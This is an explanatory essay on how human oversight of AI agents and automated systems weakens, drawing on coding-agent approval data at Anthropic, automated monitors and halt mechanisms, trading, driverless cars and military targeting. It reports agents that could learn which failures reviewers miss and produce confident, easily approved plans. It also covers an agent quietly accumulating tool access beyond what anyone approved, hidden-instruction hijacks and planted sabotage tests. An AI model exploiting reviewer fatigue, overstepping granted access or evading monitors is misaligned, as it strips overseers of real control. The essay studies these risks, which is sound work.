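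The model assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort, so it leaves out professional pride. But experiments find that people try less hard when AI is better. In a field experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 CVs with the help of AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, more precise AI advice reduced the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%. The recruiters were more accurate overall with a less precise AI. In the fact-checking experiment, seeing the AI's estimates reduced effort by only about 10%, and people still did better with them than without. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that good incentives can improve decisions made with AI but that bad ones can make them worse.

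### How oversight wears people down

All of these experiments were short. Over months or years, reviewers may also lose the skills they need and so be least ready to take over when the machine fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who oversee AI agents are usually using the agent to do their own work, and it asks for permission so often that they stop reading the requests.

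Mitchell and colleagues also describe how bad oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. A tired user is more likely to approve a plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training on these approvals would produce more plans of that kind. An agent might learn which of its failures people tend to miss. Each step is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the whole feedback loop.

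Their remedies are partly for developers. An agent could ask users to write down their own view before it shows them its recommendation, or it could finish a batch of related actions and present them together, so that people make fewer and better decisions. Employers could plant errors, rotate staff, limit the length of shifts and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also make sure that nobody approves work from which they stand to benefit. Some employers might track whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of surveillance and that people will adapt to whatever their employer measures. (A reviewer can always leave the window open and make a cup of tea.)

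The trial by Everett and colleagues partly tests the first remedy. Doctors who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's did no better overall than those who saw the AI's first, and they scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. But committing to an answer first should help most when the AI is wrong, and the trial had few such cases because its AI was very good.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will learn to work with agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Cost is a more serious difficulty for a supervised firm, because breaks, rotations and practice without AI take up human time that a less careful rival saves.

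### Chess and mathematics

Chess is the usual example of people and machines doing better together. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent could each consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that was open to any combination of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had chess programs, apparently because they used theirs better.

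It is hard to say exactly when this advantage ended. Gwern thought it was already fading by about 2007, but Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that at a 2014 tournament, teams of people and programs won 53 games and programs alone won 42. Neither is strong evidence, because Gwern was judging from a handful of events and the 2014 totals depend on how many teams and programs took part.

Chess programs have become far stronger since then. In correspondence chess, where players can use programs and have days to think about each move, the leading players now draw almost all their games. If human judgment still added much, the best players would presumably win more often. But good enough play by both sides may always lead to a draw, in which case even a player with better judgment would not win more often.

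In mathematics, people no longer need to check each step of a proof once it is written in Lean, as with the Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's agents. In the earlier formula's terms, Lean catches almost every invalid step and never turns a right answer into a wrong one, which no human reviewer can match.

People still choose the question and have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they mean. Lean would accept a proof about a fluid under an outside force as well as one about a fluid left to itself, although these are different theorems. But reading the statement and its definitions takes far less time than reading the proof, and that time doesn't grow with the proof's length. A supervised operation can therefore be nearly as fast as an autonomous one if people can state exactly what they want and a machine can check the result, neither of which is possible for Christiano's conference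 organiser.

### Rare disasters and other people's aims

For ordinary work, then, human reviewers are most likely to help when they know something the AI doesn't, see mainly the cases the AI is unsure about, and find mistakes often enough to stay alert. A doctor who has examined the patient may well know something the AI doesn't, but the doctors in these trials had only the same written case as the AI.

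Beating the AI on average is also a demanding test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three things oversight can achieve. A person can take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that together they do better than either would alone. Most of these experiments tested the last of the three, which is the hardest. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which a test of average accuracy can miss.

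Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 99% of them right. Of its 100 mistakes, 99 cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 million. A reviewer corrects half of the mistakes but turns 1% of the right answers into new $1,000 mistakes, so the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 149. The expected cost still falls, from about $1.1 million to about $650,000, because the reviewer has an even chance of correcting the $1 million mistake.

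The trials are too small to show whether a reviewer would catch a rare, disastrous mistake. Everett and colleagues analysed 254 cases. If an AI made such a mistake once in 10,000 cases, a trial of that size would have only a 2.5% chance of including one. Researchers would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance. Research on vigilance suggests that reviewers would catch these mistakes less often than ordinary ones, because people usually stop expecting rare mistakes.

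The experiments also leave out disagreements about what the work is for. The researchers decided in advance which answers were right, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that their statements were politically neutral and that participants wanted the same thing as the designers, apart from the effort involved. In a real firm, an AI may be pursuing something its owners don't want, or the owners may want something that hurts other people. An experiment that scored loan decisions by profit would count it as an error if a loan officer refused a profitable loan that would ruin the borrower. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that beating the AI is the wrong test when its aims conflict with human values, or when law or ethics rules out full automation. But a firm whose loan officer refuses the loan will still make less money than a competitor that approves it.

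## What has happened to supervision in AI companies and other businesses

AI companies are a good place to look for the drift that Christiano and Hendrycks predicted. They compete fiercely, and their staff use new models before anyone else. Nearly all of their work is digital, so human approval can cause much of the delay.

### Anthropic's figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025, according to Anthropic's June article *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

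Even so, people have far more code to read. If reviewing one engineer's daily output took a colleague half an hour in 2024, it would take four hours at eight times the volume.

Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it. If they can't keep up with Claude, Anthropic wrote, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". It added that code review had already become a bottleneck and explained this with Amdahl's law, as Gwern had ten years earlier. Claude now reviews every proposed change before it enters the company's codebase. When Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that had led to incidents on the company's website, claude.ai.

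Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. On the scale used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI, an AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. In over 90% of cases, Claude either led the work or did a large part of it under closer direction. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

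By this definition, a person supervises all of the 26%. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that the definition doesn't require this person to understand the work, so the supervision could be effective or nominal. The paper quotes two OpenAI researchers who suggest that some of it is nominal. One, Daniel Selsam, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The other, known as roon, thought that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are only two people, but they work where the pressure to stop reading code should be greatest.

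Anthropic produced these figures about itself. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reviewed an earlier risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor figures like these from inside the company.

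### Clicking "approve"

Coding agents provide the most direct measurements of supervision, because the software records every approval. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file, but users could let it proceed without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts numbers on the shift described earlier, in which experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

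However, the comparison is partly between different people. Someone had to use Claude Code about five times a day to reach 750 sessions in the roughly five months of data, and such people may have been more trusting from the start. Interruptions also aren't always supervision. The user supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

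People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who build their own software on Claude, Anthropic found that people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. As Christiano expected, approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

By the summer, most approvals that people gave in Claude Code were close to automatic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that nobody is reading them. To test whether people were, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a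 clearly dangerous command. It then ran an automated check on the same commands.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Together they would have caught only 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

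Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team customers in August. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

The experiment is strong evidence that approving each action had become oversight in name only. It is weaker evidence that the automated check is good enough, because the testers were not risking their own code and Anthropic sells the product. The check also looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so a program that runs safely but does the wrong thing would pass.

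People seem to pay attention when the question is worth their time. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of these rejections presumably happen because users have changed their minds about what they want, but they still steer the work. Firms may therefore supervise more effectively by asking people about a few plans than about hundreds of commands.

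### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. It treats *oversight capacity*, which is how much an organisation could provide with its staff, expertise and tools, as a separate quantity. Suppose a company's research needs 1,000 hours of careful review a week, and its staff could provide 600 but provide only 400. The gap is 600 hours, of which 400 come from a lack of capacity and 200 from the company's choice not to use all the capacity it has. Competition could cause the first part by leading the company to hire too few reviewers, and the second by leading it to rush the ones it has.

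Automation can widen the gap by producing more experiments and code to review, by reducing the number of researchers, or by leaving them without the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave fuller records than human colleagues do and a company can monitor them constantly without anyone objecting. AI may make fewer mistakes than people, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check AI's work. Chan and colleagues note that researchers might instead spend that time making AI more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

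One proposal lists 14 things to measure. For example, a company could tell an AI to sabotage experiments and count how often the company's normal oversight catches the sabotage. It could also record what share of AI-written work is defective under different amounts of review, and keep a list of the actions that AI systems may take without approval. Anthropic's measurements cover part of this, but they don't show how much review the work needed, so nobody can calculate the gap from them.

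Public code gives a rough idea of how human attention is changing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analyses AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its original level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Because the amount of code nearly tripled, reviewers were probably writing at least as many comments in total as before, though this is approximate because the figures cover slightly different groups. Reviewers seem to be giving each line less attention because they have more code to read, not because they have become lazier.

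The share of changes that received any human review was much steadier, at around 80% for changes without signs of AI use. A rule requiring human review of every change would therefore have missed most of the decline.

### Testing whether people understand

*Comprehension audits* would test directly whether people understand the work they approve. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or software, studies it, and calls the people responsible for it to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at short notice. They have to explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. Each important part must have at least one person there who understands it. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the industry can.

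The auditor can pass the work, pass it on condition that the team fills certain gaps, or fail it. After a failure, the company has to stop releasing anything that depends on the work until the team can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release.

If a share *f* of all the company's projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

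1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give the company a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, it needs 90 audits. At a given failure rate, the number of audits needn't grow as AI produces more work, which is an advantage over reviewing every project for approval.

But the audits only check whether staff understand the work, and staff have to learn it first. If a team's output grows eightfold, it has eight times as much to understand, unless the important parts grow more slowly than the code. A company that takes the audits seriously may have to slow down to pass them, while a rival without audits won't. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* acknowledges that companies could weaken the audits under competitive pressure and says the best protection would be to require audits at every company.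 No company has tried them yet, so nobody knows how many teams would pass.

### Work that AI still does badly alone

There is considerable evidence that AI can't yet do open-ended work without people. If it could, companies that removed them should be pulling ahead. Anthropic says that Claude can already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to choose. On the company's most open-ended tasks, Claude clearly succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May, up from 26% six months earlier, though another copy of Claude did the grading.

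Agents have done much better on a problem with a clear score. In an experiment Anthropic published in April, they looked for ways a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

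The models are also getting better at judging what to do next. Anthropic identified 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, then asked Claude what it would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Claude's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated Claude's suggestion higher only about 20% of the time. People who could tell these two situations apart would still add a lot.

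In ordinary paid work, the best agents are improving quickly from a low level. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. Human judges found Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test began. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried tasks from Epoch's own work in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

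Trials of businesses run by AI have been small. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. Staff also talked it into discounts. Later that year, with newer models and a procedure that made Claude check costs before quoting a price, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Today's models are much better, but a business still has to cope with customers who want to take advantage of it.

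Some businesses have nonetheless found that they can't involve people in every decision. Zach Maybury of the betting company DraftKings told a conference, "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops" (Oreskovic, 2026, *How to run a company*). Diya Jolly of the accounting software firm Xero thought that agents could do a lot on their own where an answer is clearly right or wrong, but that it was hard to remove people from decisions that need judgment. That view fits the research results fairly well.

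### Supervision by exception

AI companies increasingly let agents act and involve people only when something looks wrong. Mint reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked one in 47,000. Another system checked the agents' work afterwards and sent about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person.

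One full-time reviewer would have 48 minutes for each of those 50 cases, which is enough to read them properly. But the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 370 a second. If a person had to approve each one, and each approval took ten seconds, Anthropic would need about 3,700 reviewers on duty day and night.

Supervision by exception also depends on being able to stop agents quickly. Suppose a company's central system can halt all of its agents within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic's agents made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. At that pace, most agents would make at most one more decision before they stopped, but a fleet of 30,000 would make about 13,000 in total.

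The delay before anyone orders a halt is likely to matter more. In March an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). Another 35 seconds would have made hardly any difference. A halt also can't bring back data that an agent has already published or deleted.

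This kind of supervision still lets people stop the work, and it saves their attention for cases that may deserve it. But unlike people who approve each action, they can't refuse an action in advance, except where an automated check does it for them. They also no longer learn how the ordinary work is done, and they might need that knowledge to recognise a bad case when it reaches them.

Supervision then depends on the monitors. In *When AI agents slip the leash* (The Indian Express), Chetan Arora of Monash University describes an agent that gradually gains access to more tools until it is doing far more than anyone approved, although no single step looks alarming. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for the UK AI Security Institute and found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are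 weakening, some faster than they had expected. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an Anthropic finding that one kind of real-time check can add over 20% to the cost of running a model, which gives firms under pressure a reason to cut monitoring too.

### Competition, convenience and better models

People have clearly stopped approving many individual actions, but Christiano's argument is about whether competition makes them stop. In coding, much of the change seems to be due to convenience. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention after too many requests. The testers' refusal rate fell from 17% to 5% within a single session, although no competitor was overtaking them during that time.

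Better models explain some of it as well. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3. A sensible supervisor would intervene less when the work improves. But users were also giving the agent more freedom between model releases. From October 2025 to January 2026, the length of its longest turns nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and rose smoothly rather than jumping whenever a new model came out. (It fell somewhat afterwards, perhaps because many new users had joined.)

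The effect of competition is harder to isolate. Anthropic says that business customers who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. If the check caused all of this, a firm that kept asking its programmers for approval would submit a fifth fewer changes than rivals that use the check. That disadvantage is noticeable, but tiny beside the 51-fold gap in the earlier speed-limit example. Keener firms may have adopted the check first, in which case its own effect is smaller. However, people asked for approval grant 97% of requests, often without much thought, so a firm whose staff actually read everything would fall further behind.

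None of these measurements compares firms under strong competitive pressure with similar firms under little. That comparison would be the best test of Christiano's forecast, especially if the firms used the same models and tools. For now, convenience and better models can explain most of the approval data. Anthropic's review bottleneck shows why competition could matter more later. Once a company's output depends on how fast its people can read, it has an obvious incentive to have them read less.

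Competition can also improve the automated checks that replace human approval. Anthropic advertises its check partly on safety, and paid an outside firm to compare it with OpenAI's Codex. With the check on, hidden instructions hijacked none of three Claude models in 720 attempts on each. They hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol, running with Codex's own automatic review, in 5.83% of attempts. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect customers to reward this kind of safety, because a customer can tell when an agent has leaked its data. Customers would find it much harder to tell whether anyone at the company that built the agent still understands how it works.

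## What has happened to supervision in trading, driverless cars and weapons

Trading firms, taxi companies and armies have been taking people out of decisions for longer than AI companies have, and their reasons are easier to see. A trader who waits for approval misses the trade. A taxi company that puts a safety driver in each driverless car still has to pay a driver. A drone that needs a remote pilot is useless once the enemy jams its radio.

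### Races won by microseconds

In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial trades. Computers now handle nearly all of them. The change made trading much cheaper for investors, mostly in its early years.

Trading firms race for speed because prices that ought to move together don't always adjust at the same moment. If the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, anyone still offering a related fund at the old price is selling it too cheaply. Fast firms try to buy the fund before the seller can cancel the offer. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*.

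Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (2021), using the London Stock Exchange's message records from autumn 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, which contain only the winners, these records include the orders and cancellations that arrived too late, so the researchers could see who lost and by how much. The records covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

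The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races to trade a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react, which is at least 25,000 times as long. Nobody can approve an order within the winning margin, so people can only set limits on a trading program beforehand and switch it off afterwards.

Six firms won 82% of the races, and the average race was worth about £2. But races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. Other investors pay for this, because anyone who offers to trade has to allow for the risk of being caught with an old price. The cost is about half a basis point, or £5 on a trade of £100,000.

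### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The fund manager Waddell & Reed had scheduled a sale of 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for 2:32 that afternoon, according to Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash*. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly traded them among themselves, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster.

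The program finished in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year the same firm had taken more than five hours to make a similar sale, using manual orders as well as programs that took account of price. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, gave that explanation. CME, which runs the futures exchange, disputed it. In a reply reproduced in Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME said that the sale made up less than 9% of the volume while it was under way and that the market was already falling. If CME is right, better supervision at Waddell & Reed might not have prevented the crash, because the crash came from many firms' programs reacting to one another.

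On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later found that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, so that server ran old code that should no longer have been in use. Before trading opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody treated them as warnings. After trading opened, it sent millions of orders to the market while handling 212 customer orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made it worse.

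Knight's staff were on the loop throughout and had every reason to stop the losses, but they couldn't work out what was happening fast enough. Outside investors rescued the firm within days, and a competitor took it over the following year. The market punished Knight about as severely as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but its rivals did not go back to approving orders by hand.

### Making speed matter less

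Exchanges and regulators have instead tried to limit the damage that fast programs can do, or to make speed less valuable.

A *circuit breaker* halts trading after a large price movement. During the flash crash, CME's system paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. This is one case, and prices might have recovered anyway, but it suggests that even a very short pause can stop a chain reaction between programs. Longer halts give people time to think. American exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, as it did several times in March 2020.

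Halts can also disrupt trading. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Traders then struggled to price funds because some of the shares in those funds were not trading.

A *speed bump* delays orders by a tiny, fixed amount of time. If it delayed everyone equally, the fastest firm would still be first, so the exchange has to exempt some actions. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds but updates certain resting orders immediately, so their prices can change before a faster trader can trade against them. Other exchanges have proposed delaying only the traders who try to take an existing offer. Regulators have not agreed on whether this is fair, and in 2020 the SEC rejected one such proposal from the exchange operator Cboe.

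*Frequent batch auctions* go further. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which happens one time in 10,000. The rest of the time, the firms have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races this way would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They calculated this from the profits of the races rather than measuring it at an exchange that had switched.

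The proposal is attractive because nobody outside the race benefits much from a price that adjusts 10 microseconds sooner. The winner's gains come largely from someone else, so society loses very little if everybody is slowed down. But exchanges sell fast data feeds and space near their computers to the firms that race, which gives them a reason to leave things as they are. None of these measures puts a person back in charge of individual orders, because a tenth of a second is still too short for anyone to read one.

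### Taking out the safety driver

Taxi companies have a simpler reason to remove people, which is to save on wages. Suppose a safety driver and a remote assistant each cost $25 an hour. A driver in every car adds $25 to each car's hourly cost, while an assistant who covers 43 cars adds 58 cents.

Waymo's *Advice, not control: the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that in February about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, roughly one for every 43 cars, for a fleet of 3,000 that drove over four million miles a week. That is about 340 miles for each hour of an assistant's time. In China, regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to HumanProgress (2026), but they have since loosened the rule.

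The remote assistants who support driverless cars mostly don't drive them. When a car's software has low confidence in how to proceed, it sends them a request for advice, which it can then follow or reject. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes seven American companies' answers to questions about this work. All seven refused to say how often their staff step in, so nobody outside the companies can tell how autonomous the cars are. Tesla said its staff could also take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

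Remote staff are too far away to protect a car from sudden danger. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, and a message takes about 250 milliseconds to travel one way between them and a car. At 65 miles an hour, the car covers about 7 metres in that time, before an assistant can begin to react. Assistants can also give harmful advice. All the companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, but federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

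A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how remote assistance can become the bottleneck Christiano described. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. According to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford CIS, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog delayed some of them. Some cars blocked others. Seventy assistants are plenty when requests arrive one at a time. But if a tenth of a fleet of 3,000 cars requests help at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits about two minutes.

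Taking over a driverless car in person during an emergency is even slower. During a shooting in early 2026, a police officer needed about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo, then nearly a minute to switch off the automatic driving and move the car, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### Permits, crashes and pace

Waymo began carrying the public without safety drivers in Arizona in 2020. By November 2026 it was providing over half a million trips a week. According to a passage quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026), its safety report covers 220 million driverless miles and finds 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have caused.

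Tesla started its service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. Even with these monitors, its cars crashed three to nine times as often as human drivers, depending on whether the comparison allows for human crashes not reported to the police. In January 2026 Tesla offered its first rides without a monitor on board, but Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* found that monitors were following those cars in other Teslas. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that by August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision.

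Tesla's cars had driven 3.1 million miles with no safety employee on board by 18 October. Tesla reports that they injured nobody and estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 crashes with injuries over the same distance. If that estimate is right, human drivers would have had about a one in 9,000 chance of causing none. But Tesla counts an injury only if its car made first contact, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), and the cars mostly keep to low-speed routes. The distance is also too short to show much about rarer accidents. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have hit an average of 0.52 pedestrians or cyclists, so they would have had a 59% chance of hitting none.

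Permits have clearly affected which cars still carry a safety driver. Tesla runs driverless taxis in Texas and Florida, but its cars in California still have safety drivers, and the state treats the service like a chauffeured one. The company and its technology are much the same in all three states, but the rules differ. This is unusually good evidence that a regulator can keep a person in place when a firm would rather not pay for one.

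California can also take back permission it has given. Waymo launched freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused the service, recalled all 3,871 cars to change their software, and returned to freeways in July. In November, three cars entered another construction zone, and a fourth tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states as well. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, but its taxis still run on ordinary streets. Rules adopted in April let the state restrict one kind of driving without shutting down a whole company.

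Waymo has usually been more cautious than its driverless-car rivals, yet the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) still calls it the virtually undisputed leader. The more aggressive Cruise lost its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. But Tesla is catching up. In mid-November it had 1,507 cars registered for driverless use in Texas against Waymo's 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), although a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Tesla extended its two-seat Cybercab taxis to Dallas in the same week that Waymo stopped using freeways.

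A firm can be cautious without keeping a human driver. Waymo was the careful firm, and it was able to remove the driver years before Tesla did because its cars were good enough. The industry's history fits part of Christiano's forecast, since every leading firm is removing the driver as soon as it can. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's, since the firm that made its cars reliable first has so far done best.

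### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Most of these drones are cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by video. Both sides jam the radio link, which tends to fail near the target, where the drone is low and the jammer is close.

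One solution is to let the drone finish the attack alone. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone towards it for the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs fewer than two drones per hit on average, instead of five to ten.

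A person still chooses the target in this arrangement, but can no longer call off the attack after the link is lost, even if a child walks up to the vehicle in the last few seconds. The next step is for the drone to find its own target, which would also let it attack places that no radio signal reaches. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that could attack without any link to its operator. The panel didn't establish whether the drone had killed anyone that way.

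Armies can get around jamming without making drones autonomous. Both Russia and Ukraine fly drones that pilots control through a thin trailing fibre-optic cable, which no one can jam. But the cable limits the drone's range and movement, and each drone still needs a pilot, so an attack with a thousand drones would need a thousand pilots. Better cables might weaken the argument that jamming makes autonomy necessary, but they wouldn't ease the shortage of pilots.

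Missile defence leaves people even less time to react, because an incoming missile may arrive within seconds. Ships and missile batteries have therefore had automatic modes for decades. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. The crews could override the computer but had very little time to decide whether it was wrong.

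American policy does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and it requires senior officials to review some of these weapons two more times than usual. A former Pentagon official who worked on the policy explains this in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), and complains that many officers wrongly think the policy bans such weapons.

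### Twenty seconds a target

AI also speeds up the choice of targets for ordinary bombs and missiles. The Pentagon's Maven system, which combines data from many sensors on a map and suggests targets, was in use in every American regional command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In 2024 an American officer told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. These figures don't show whether he spent less time judging each target or only less time on routine work such as copying coordinates.

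In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army disputed the account, saying that Lavender was only a database for comparing intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

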